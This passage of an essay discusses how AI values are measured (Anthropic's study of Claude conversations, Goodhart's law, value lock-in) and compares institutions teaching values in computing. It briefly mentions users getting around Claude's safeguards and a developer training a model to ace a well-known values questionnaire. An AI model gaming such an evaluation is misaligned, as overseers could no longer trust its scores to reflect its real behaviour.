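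A third test shows how easily wording can affect validity. Models judged claims about the human rights of 213 kinds of people, such as the claim that poor people have the right to own property. Alizadeh and colleagues counted a denial as a sign of social bias. The models made far fewer such errors when the claim was that people *should* have the right. The researchers think this is because models have learned that people aspire to be unbiased. But the models may also have read the original claims as describing the rights people actually have, in which case some denials were reasonable answers rather than signs of bias.

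### Finding values in real conversations

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude models responded to users. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended largely on judgement. They had Claude models identify the values in each conversation. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to influence the response. For example, if a user complained about a badly matched job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

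This produced 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Other values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, often when someone wanted harmful or unethical material.

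Human reviewers judged that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time. This high rate shows only that the labels fit the conversations. A reply may look professional even if no concern for professionalism shaped it, and Huang and colleagues say nobody can fully determine underlying values from conversations alone. Claude may also be inclined to find helpfulness when it labels Claude's replies, because Anthropic trained it to be helpful. Anthropic could test for this bias by asking people and another company's model to label the same conversations. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's account of validity to question more generally whether language models make sound judges.

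The definition is also much broader than most. It includes "clarity" and "thoroughness", which are qualities of good work that few people would list among their deepest values. So the 3,307 labels don't show that Claude has more values than the people in Schwartz's surveys. The study covers one company's products over one week, and 91% of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced.

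Even so, the method gave a few conversations labels that nobody at Anthropic wanted, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and a questionnaire would probably have missed these. The labels helped the researchers find cases in which users might have got around Claude's safeguards, and the researchers passed those cases on to the company's safety teams. Real conversations are the best evidence discussed here for detecting unwanted behaviour, but researchers can collect them only after a model is in use, so developers still need other tests before release.

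### When the measure becomes a target

A measure can stop being valid once people have a reason to improve the number, a problem often called Goodhart's law. When school districts used test results to decide which teachers to keep, some teachers taught to the test and some schools manipulated their scores, so high scores became weaker evidence of good teaching.

The bank could do something similar with false positive rates. Suppose its regulator objects that the software wrongly flags 20% of northern repayers and only 5% of southern ones. The bank advertises in the north and attracts 150 more applicants, all of whom are certain to repay and none of whom the software flags. The software still wrongly flags the same 10 northerners, but they are now 5% of the 200 northern repayers. The northern base rate has also fallen to 50 out of 250, or 20%, the same as in the south. All three measures are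 now equal between the two regions, although the 10 northerners are no better off.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the same effect among criminal defendants. If more people who won't reoffend enter the system and the courts release them, the false positive rate falls, even though the courts detain just as many people unnecessarily. The paper adds that making predictions worse for one group can sometimes lower that group's false positive rate. A court that equalised the rates this way would detain unlucky people instead of those who posed the greatest risk.

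Setting a target for a value may also change what people mean by it. A school that judges teachers by test results for long enough may come to equate good teaching with good results. Because of this risk, Jacobs and Wallach count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity.

This objection is strong when someone attaches rewards to a single fixed number, but much weaker when people use a measure to find problems, as Anthropic did with its rare labels. The regulator could also easily discover the bank's trick by looking at how many people the bank wrongly flagged as well as the rate. Language models may be harder to check. A developer could train a model to give admirable answers to a well-known questionnaire, and a high score would then show little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

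### When norms change after the measurement

A measurement can also go out of date because people change their minds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study what might happen when personal AI assistants learn their users' values and then influence them. Leaving out the influence of friends and some random variation, their model has two main equations:

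$$V_{t+1}=V_t+w\,(E_t-V_t)+\alpha\,(M_t-V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,M_t+\lambda\,V_t$$

- $V_t$ is the user's position on some value at time $t$, and $M_t$ is the assistant's estimate of it.
- $E_t$ is the position that best suits current social conditions.
- $w$ is how quickly the user learns from those conditions.
- $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate.
- $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates that estimate.

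Suppose the user and the assistant start at 0, and a sudden social change moves $E$ to 1. If $w$ is 0.1 and the assistant has no influence, the user reaches about 0.27 after three steps. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, she reaches only 0.18, because the assistant keeps pulling her back towards her earlier position. If the assistant instead adopts her latest position at every step, she reaches about 0.22.

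Tomašev and colleagues call the danger value lock-in. In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them. The user and the assistant may therefore keep relying on each other while their values fall behind everyone else's.

These calculations and simulations don't show that real assistants have this effect. They also assume that some set of values suits society best at any given time. The authors don't claim that such values are morally right, and they note that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. If a society were becoming more cruel, an assistant that held its users back from that change would do some good.

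If the bank surveyed its customers in 2016 about how it could use their spending records, the results may still accurately describe what the customers thought then. But they are a poor guide to what the bank should do now, so it needs to ask again. Social scientists repeat surveys for the same reason, and they don't treat a change in the results as proof that public opinion can't be measured.

### Using measures that people dispute

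Social scientists have measured contested concepts such as democracy for over fifty years without agreeing on a definition. They can do this because they state which meaning they are using, so that others can object to it or try another. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) similarly argues that inconsistent measures of fairness needn't stop people from building responsible AI. For example, ProPublica's measure of fairness in COMPAS is still disputed, but it revealed a difference that Northpointe's measure didn't, and the argument between the two organizations led to much of the later research on fairness.

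The same approach can help when values conflict. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) proposes that decision-makers give each value an explicit weight, then check how changing the weights affects the result. The weights are meant to support their judgement, not replace it. Before applying the weights, decision-makers exclude any option that violates a minimum standard for values such as dignity and justice, so that greater efficiency cannot make up for the violation.

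Suppose the bank is choosing between two systems that both meet its minimum standards. It scores the first at 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for privacy, and the second at 6 and 8. If accuracy and privacy count equally, the second system wins with an average of 7 to the first's 6.5. The first wins only if accuracy has more than about 57% of the weight. The managers can't work out the right weight from these scores. But if one of them would give accuracy 50% and another 55%, they don't need to agree, because the second system wins at both weights.

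Queloz concedes that people can compare values without a common unit, but someone who thinks privacy and accuracy lack one can still object to adding them up. If a small change in the weights reverses the bank's result, the managers should explain the reasons for their choice instead of pointing to the score.

There is a good case for imperfect measures if people can see how they work and have the power to change them. When a bank adopts a better measure, an applicant it refused under the old one gains nothing unless the bank also reopens her case.

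## Separate institutions or training inside existing departments

Methods for stating and measuring values already exist, but they are scattered across several departments and few programmers learn them. The Australian National University responded by founding an institute to create a new discipline. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning started a conference and stayed in their own departments, while Harvard sent philosophers into computer science classes.

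### A new branch of engineering

The Australian project began with a phone call from Brian Schmidt, then ANU's vice-chancellor, to Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who had spent about 20 years at the chipmaker Intel. According to The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, Bell recalled that he wanted to train engineers who also paid attention to the human side of their work. She moved to Canberra in 2017, and that September she and her colleagues created the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute). In ATSE's *Systems thinking, thinking systems, and the potential of empty spaces*, she described its purpose as establishing a new branch of engineering that would take AI "safely, responsibly, and sustainably to scale".

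In *Building a new branch of engineering*, Katherine Daniell, a professor at the institute, made almost the same case as the founders. She wrote that the world needed people to build, manage and regulate cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machines that sense and act, such as self-driving cars. She thought this required a new professional discipline, and that no existing discipline could produce it alone.

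The institute's subject was wider than values in software. Its current master's degree teaches students to see systems as "designed objects which embody values", but the staff also work on water management and the history of the telegraph. It is therefore an imperfect test of a discipline devoted to how concepts become code, though it is still the most explicit attempt to found something similar.

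The first sixteen master's students started in February 2019 with a course called Fundamentals of a New Applied Science I. A visitor to the opening wrote in Higher Education Whisperer's *New Applied Science of Cyber-physical Systems* (2019) that people rarely try to invent a discipline while teaching it, and succeed even more rarely. He cited Griffith University in Brisbane, which started teaching environmental studies in the early 1970s. Its first chairman had to work out what the field consisted of, and the university was still teaching it in 2019. He also cited the Bauhaus, the German school of art and design, which suffered from internal conflict and outside pressure.

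### Teaching a discipline into existence

Daniell and her colleagues wanted to "teach" the discipline "into existence" instead of designing it on paper first. This meant trying out a curriculum on each class, adding new research as it appeared, and revising the curriculum for the next class. Alison Kershaw, an early student, said in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Science belongs to everyone* (2025) that everyone there was working to build a new branch of engineering instead of researching an established discipline.

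Daniell explained the institute's aim of transdisciplinary work with a food comparison used by people who study collaboration. Multidisciplinary work is like a salad, because the ingredients stay separate. Interdisciplinary work is like a soup, in which some ingredients dissolve and hold the rest together. Transdisciplinary work is like a cake, because the eggs and flour can't be separated again.

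But Daniell admitted that the teachers were probably still making salad or soup. Each presented the most useful parts of their own field, such as law, physics or anthropology, with some linking material, and the students were supposed to combine them. So even the institute's own staff largely kept the methods they had brought. If the class had studied the bank's loan software, an anthropologist might have explained how people in the north of the city manage their debts, and a computer scientist how the program estimates their chance of repaying. The students would have had to work out what the first lecture implied for the second.

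This might be unavoidable in the first generation, since nobody can hold a degree in a discipline that doesn't exist yet. Daniell wrote that the institute didn't yet know whether it would produce a radical departure or "just another turn of system science".

### From a new discipline to an old name

In January 2021 the 3A Institute became the core of a new School of Cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Engineers, biologists and anthropologists developed it together in the 1940s. Bell valued it for its attention to feedback and to how people, technology and the environment affect one another.

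By taking the name "cybernetics", the school revives an eighty-year-old field whose literature it can draw on, but it has a weaker case for saying that it is founding a discipline. *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, the ANU School of Cybernetics' pack for people applying to study in 2027, describes the course as "a degree in the field of cybernetics" in response to a question about whether it is a degree in science or engineering.

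Students on the one-year course learn to frame questions about a technology. They also build simple systems in a laboratory, study cases of systems in use, and complete 140 hours of professional experience. They don't need any programming experience, because the course teaches basic Python. This suits a class of lawyers, artists and public servants. But the course seems unlikely to prepare most of them to change the training objective of a language model, or even to find the mistake in the bank's repayment records, unless they arrived with technical training.

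### The school's claims and the outside evidence

The ANU School of Cybernetics announced in *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) that its master's degree had passed a review and been accredited for another five years. It quoted unnamed reviewers who called the course "absolutely exemplary". Its first two doctoral students graduated in early 2026, according to the school's *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026). Lorenn Ruster studied responsible AI practices in entrepreneurial organisations, and Ned Cooper studied how people take part in developing machine learning. The school also says its master's graduates have taken senior posts in government, charities and industry.

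Most of the outside evidence on the ANU School of Cybernetics is unflattering and comes from leaked documents. The journalist Julie Hare published internal figures on enrolment, staff and money in The Hare Report. The student newspaper Woroni reported similar criticisms in *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, but its figures on grades came from a whistleblower who had also spoken to Hare, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other. Woroni later amended its article and apologised for not giving proper context on scholarships, staff numbers and appointments. It kept the article online, although the university had asked for a retraction.

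| Subject | The university's account | Leaked or outside figures |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Small classes often have higher grades | 91% of grades from 2019 to 2024 were high distinctions, and nobody failed |
| Completion | Graduates hold senior posts | 89 of the 121 people who enrolled have graduated |
| Staff | Headcount fell by about 30% during budget cuts | Academic posts rose from 18 to 22 between 2023 and 2025, while other posts fell from 20 to 8 |
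| Money | Industry and general revenue generally pay for scholarships | In 2023 the school brought in A$258,000 and cost A$7 million |

Hare's article probably overstates the dropout rate. She gives it as 30%, based on the difference between 121 people and 89 graduates, but that difference is 26%, and her figures include 23 people who are enrolled or still active. If all 23 are among those who haven't graduated, only nine people, or about 7%, have left.

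The leaked documents put the cybernetics school's shortfall at about A$228,000 per student in 2023, compared with A$22,000 at the university's School of Music. The cybernetics figure counts all the school's spending as teaching, although some of the money must have paid for research and short courses. Even so, the school cost 27 times what it brought in, so it depended on surpluses from elsewhere. The School of Computing, in the same college, made about A$24 million that year. A former senior academic told Hare that a university might reasonably subsidise a small school like this for strategic reasons.

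Outsiders can't easily check most of these numbers. Claire Fenwicke, the editor of a Canberra news site, asked the university for the school's staff, student and scholarship numbers in August 2025, and it sent her a notice of refusal in November. Her published correspondence, *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board* (2025), shows that the university then treated her request as withdrawn because she hadn't replied within 14 days.

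Bell became vice-chancellor in 2024 and began a large programme of cuts. She resigned in September 2025. Julie Bishop, the chancellor, wrote in *Message from the Chancellor* (2025) that Bell would take leave and later return to the school. In 2026 the school was still taking applications for a class of up to 20, at a fee of A$39,925 for Australians.

This is not yet a discipline by Turner's definition, which requires universities to exchange graduates. The school advertises its degree as the only master's in applied cybernetics in the world, which also means that no other university has copied it after seven classes. Cooper, who trained at the school, has found a research post at Cornell, but he works there on the design of human-AI interaction and on AI governance. This suggests that Cornell values him for his contribution to fields that already existed.

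Two doctorates are too few to judge a research programme by, and most new fields would look weak after nine years. But the school's history shows that a university can create a discipline's posts and degrees well before anyone agrees on its methods.

### A conference without a department

Research on fairness in machine learning developed in the opposite order. A few computer scientists organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at a machine learning conference in 2014. The workshop became an annual event, and in 2018 its community held a separate conference in New York. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, adopted the conference the following year. It is now called FAccT, and lawyers, sociologists and philosophers publish there alongside computer scientists.

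One of the best-known papers from the first conference, *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer mistakes with darker-skinned women. Researchers didn't need a new degree to do this work. They only needed to know how to compare error rates and to think of comparing them by skin tone and gender.

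The conference has also published work that combines disciplines more deeply, including Jacobs and Wallach's account of construct validity. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), written by a lawyer, a sociologist and several computing researchers, describes mistakes that engineers make when they treat fairness as a property of the program alone. One mistake is to reuse a fairness tool in a setting where it makes no sense, as a bank could easily do if it bought its loan software from a hiring company.

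The community has an object of study, a shared literature and a technical vocabulary, and lacks only degrees and departments from Krishnan's list of what makes a discipline. It has had far more influence than the 3A Institute.

The comparison with the conference is not entirely fair, because its members' home departments pay their salaries and teach them statistics. Someone with a doctorate in computer science can spend three years on fairness knowing that there are jobs in computer science afterwards. The conference also started with a narrower subject, and some of its central questions, such as how to compare error rates between groups, suited methods that computer scientists already had.

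### What the conference neglects

The same history has left gaps in whom the research covers. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), by Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues, examined where the people in the data came from in 128 papers from the 2018 to 2022 conferences. In 84% of the papers, everyone came from Western countries, and in 63% everyone came from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. This is partly a matter of convenience, since anyone can download a well-known American dataset. Researchers who recruited local people for interviews or surveys did the most to widen the range. The gaps matter in practice because a measure of fairness based on American racial categories may be of little use to a bank in India that needs to check for caste bias.

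These figures describe the people whom researchers studied, not the researchers, and they don't measure how well the papers dealt with those people. Abeba Birhane and colleagues come closer to assessing that in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022). They read papers from FAccT and a similar conference on AI and ethics, and noted whether each dealt with a concrete use of AI and whether it named the groups who might be harmed. They concluded that most papers had commendable goals but considered harm to marginalised groups only superficially. Other readers might judge the papers more generously, but a paper that proves a theorem about "group A" and "group B" is clearly less informative about what happens to someone who is refused a loan.

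Members of the FAccT community have also studied the conference's papers critically. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Benjamin Laufer and colleagues coded the papers' topics, methods and disciplinary roots, analysed which papers cited which, and surveyed people connected with the conference. The study focused partly on the difficulty of turning research into wider benefit. That year, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft compared the conference with medicine and public health, where researchers have long worried about companies paying for evaluations of their own products. Technology companies employ some of FAccT's authors and have sponsored its meetings.

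A new department might not avoid these problems. The School of Cybernetics lists Microsoft, Meta and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia among its contributors in *What is cybernetics?*, and companies would probably be among the first to offer money to any similar school. A department could do more than a conference about the choice of subjects, because it can hire an anthropologist who works in rural India instead of waiting for her to submit a paper.

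### The case for working inside existing departments

The best argument for training people inside existing departments is that programmers make decisions about values during technical work. A programmer at a bank affects fairness when she chooses the records used to train a model, writes its objective and sets its threshold. She may not recognise these as choices about values, and probably nobody from another department will be there to point it out. If she learned to ask whom the records leave out in the same class where she learned to train a model, she might ask it at work.

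A separate profession could make this worse. If the bank employed graduates in values and software, the programmers might leave fairness to them, as many programmers leave security to a security team. The graduates would then see the software only after others had made the important choices. Venkatasubramanian, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society*, say that attempts to add ethical structure to a system already in use rarely succeed.

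The other half of the argument is that a new discipline would be worse at catching its own mistakes. Philosophers will correct a colleague who defines fairness badly, as statisticians will correct one who misreads the repayment records, and both fields have centuries of past mistakes to learn from. In a new discipline, the same small group would write the definitions, collect the data and review one another's papers, and it might take years to notice an error that any of the older fields would have caught. For example, researchers needed only ordinary statistics to find the fault in the medical software that predicted costs.

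Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, including Helen Nissenbaum, wrote for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research. They think computer scientists are used to reasoning rigorously, but mainly about mathematics, and need help from the humanities and social sciences to clarify concepts such as privacy and autonomy. They think computer scientists can help those fields in return, because they are good at stating problems precisely and showing what is impossible. For example, computer scientists showed that certain measures of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, which philosophers hadn't noticed despite arguing about equal treatment for a very long time.

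Their proposals would cost more than simply encouraging collaboration. They want large research centres led jointly by people from computing, the humanities and the social sciences, and grants that last longer than the usual two or three years. They would start training early, because people who have finished a doctorate may already have narrow habits, and would offer summer schools for doctoral students, fellowships in a second field, and certificates for undergraduates. They report "great success" with summer schools but give no figures, and they don't compare any of these measures with a separate department. Their paper therefore states the case for partnership well but does not test it.

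### Philosophers in computer science classes

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme is the best-known example of training inside existing departments. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started it in 2017, and Grosz, Grant and colleagues described it in *Embedded EthiCS* (2019). Harvard already offered a course on the ethics of intelligent systems, but most students never took it, and those who did could still regard ethics as separate from programming.

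In the programme, a philosopher, often a graduate student, works with the lecturer of an ordinary computer science course to find an ethical problem that the technical material itself raises. The philosopher then teaches a class on it, and the students do an assignment. A machine learning course, for instance, had a class on discrimination, and an interface design course had one on users with disabilities. Because many courses take part, students meet such questions several times before they graduate.

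With the bank's loan software as the example, students might first train a model on the repayment records. In the philosopher's class they would compare the false positive rates for north and south, find that they can't equalise every measure, and have to defend a choice. The assignment could ask them to write what they would tell a refused applicant. They would not learn much moral philosophy in that time, but they would learn that choosing a measure requires a reason, from a teacher who can judge whether the reason is good.

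The arrangement suits a university because the lecturer doesn't have to become a philosopher, the philosophy department trains its own students to explain ethics to engineers, and no new school is needed. Its weakness is that a class and an assignment in each course may be enough time to make students notice a problem, but not to teach them how to interview borrowers or test whether a measure is valid.

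### What the values analysis study found

Embedded teaching spread faster than evidence for it accumulated. Matthew Kopec, Meica Magnani and colleagues tried to provide such evidence in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), a study of a programme at Northeastern University in Boston. In the programme, computer science students practise working out which values a technology affects and how its design could change that. The evidence came from what students on courses with these modules reported in surveys.

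The modules appeared to improve students' moral attitudes, or roughly how much they thought ethical questions mattered to their work. Students also felt better prepared afterwards for the ethical problems they might meet in their careers. Kopec and colleagues stressed that Northeastern has no doctoral programme in philosophy. Most universities lack Harvard's supply of philosophy graduate students, so success at Northeastern suggests that many more places could copy the approach.

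But students who say they feel prepared may not be. After a class on privacy, a student knows what answer her teachers hope for and may give it out of politeness. She may also feel more confident without being any better at spotting a problem, and misplaced confidence could do harm. The researchers were evaluating their own university's programme, which is normal for research on teaching but gives them a reason to hope for good results.

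Above all, surveys of students can't show what they will do at work years later. For that, researchers would need to follow graduates who took the modules and similar graduates who didn't. They could start with a cheaper test. Six months after the course, they could give both groups loan records that leave out refused applicants and ask for a model that predicts repayment, without mentioning ethics. If those who took the modules asked about the missing applicants more often, that would be much better evidence than how ready they say they are.

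Even perfect training would not remove the obstacles inside companies. Francine, the worker who objected to helping a client that harmed migrant families, already had the right attitudes.

### Asking more of computing research

In *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a similar approach for research. They want computing researchers to consider ethical and social consequences from the start of a project. Universities and funders should help build the necessary expertise, and researchers should have access to scholars who can advise them. Funders should also require applicants to discuss these consequences and judge what they write, and publishers should make sure that papers address them.

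These recommendations go further than teaching, because they attach ethics to grants and publications, which researchers can't ignore. They also create work for specialists. If every computing department needs someone to consult about values, someone has to train and employ those people. A supporter of a new discipline could reasonably ask where these specialists will come from. The Academies essentially answer that existing social scientists and ethicists can do this work if they learn more about computing.

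The report is strong evidence of what senior researchers think, but it is not independent confirmation that embedded ethics works, because Grosz, who chaired the committee, co-founded the Harvard programme. There is also a risk that researchers who must write a paragraph on social consequences will learn to write one that raises no concerns. Funders could reduce this risk by including a social scientist on the panel with the power to reject a proposal.

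In *On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines* (2023), Virginia Dignum and colleagues call for research that goes beyond disciplines without settling into a new one. They want an environment that values diversity, where people from different fields create and criticise new frameworks. On this view, disagreement between a lawyer and an engineer about fairness is useful and should stay in the open. This is close to Mulligan and colleagues' reason for keeping the different meanings of fairness apart, and almost the opposite of Daniell's cake, whose ingredients nobody can identify afterwards.

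Keeping disagreement open seems right for research, because a merged discipline could settle the question out of habit when people should keep debating it. This is less helpful to the bank, which has to choose a threshold by Monday. But its managers could record which definition they rejected and why, so that an applicant or a regulator can reopen the question.

### How each arrangement could fail

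A new discipline could fail by becoming isolated. Its members would publish in their own journals, which engineers would probably overlook, as they already do most of anthropology. Its graduates would also take a career risk. Computer science departments may think they are too weak at programming and philosophy departments that they are too weak at argument, and there would be few departments in their own field. The first students take the greatest risk, which may be why all sixteen of the 3A Institute's first students reportedly had tax-free scholarships of A$50,000.

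Outsiders would also find it hard to judge the work. If nine in ten grades in a physics department were high distinctions, physicists elsewhere could check whether the exams were too easy. Nobody outside Canberra teaches the same degree in applied cybernetics, so there is no obvious group of outside experts to decide whether the high grades there reflect lenient marking or, as the university implied in its remark about small groups, a carefully chosen class. A new discipline could ask engineers, philosophers and social scientists to examine its students, at least until it had peers of its own.

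Work inside existing departments is more likely to fail by being marginal. If a philosopher teaches one class on a machine learning course, the lecturer can drop it when the syllabus gets crowded, and students can see how few marks her assignment carries. If she is on a temporary contract, she may leave just as she has learned enough computer science to be useful. Her best paper may also count for little with either department, since philosophers tend to value journal articles and computer scientists conference papers. FAccT eases this problem by letting authors present work without publishing it in the proceedings, so they can send it to a journal later.

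Dignum and colleagues warn that interdisciplinary research is hard to evaluate and that universities often fail to reward it in promotion decisions. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues agree and want new measures of success for such work, but neither group has shown that universities will adopt new measures. Without them, ambitious young researchers have good reason to stay in the mainstream of their own fields, and the modules depend on enthusiasts.

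A lecturer can replace a useless module the next year, but closing a school is slow and painful because it has permanent staff, a building and students halfway through their degrees. That favours trying modules and joint projects first. They are also fragile because they are easy to end, so a university that wants them to last would have to give the philosopher a permanent post, let both departments judge her for promotion, and make her assignments count towards the degree.
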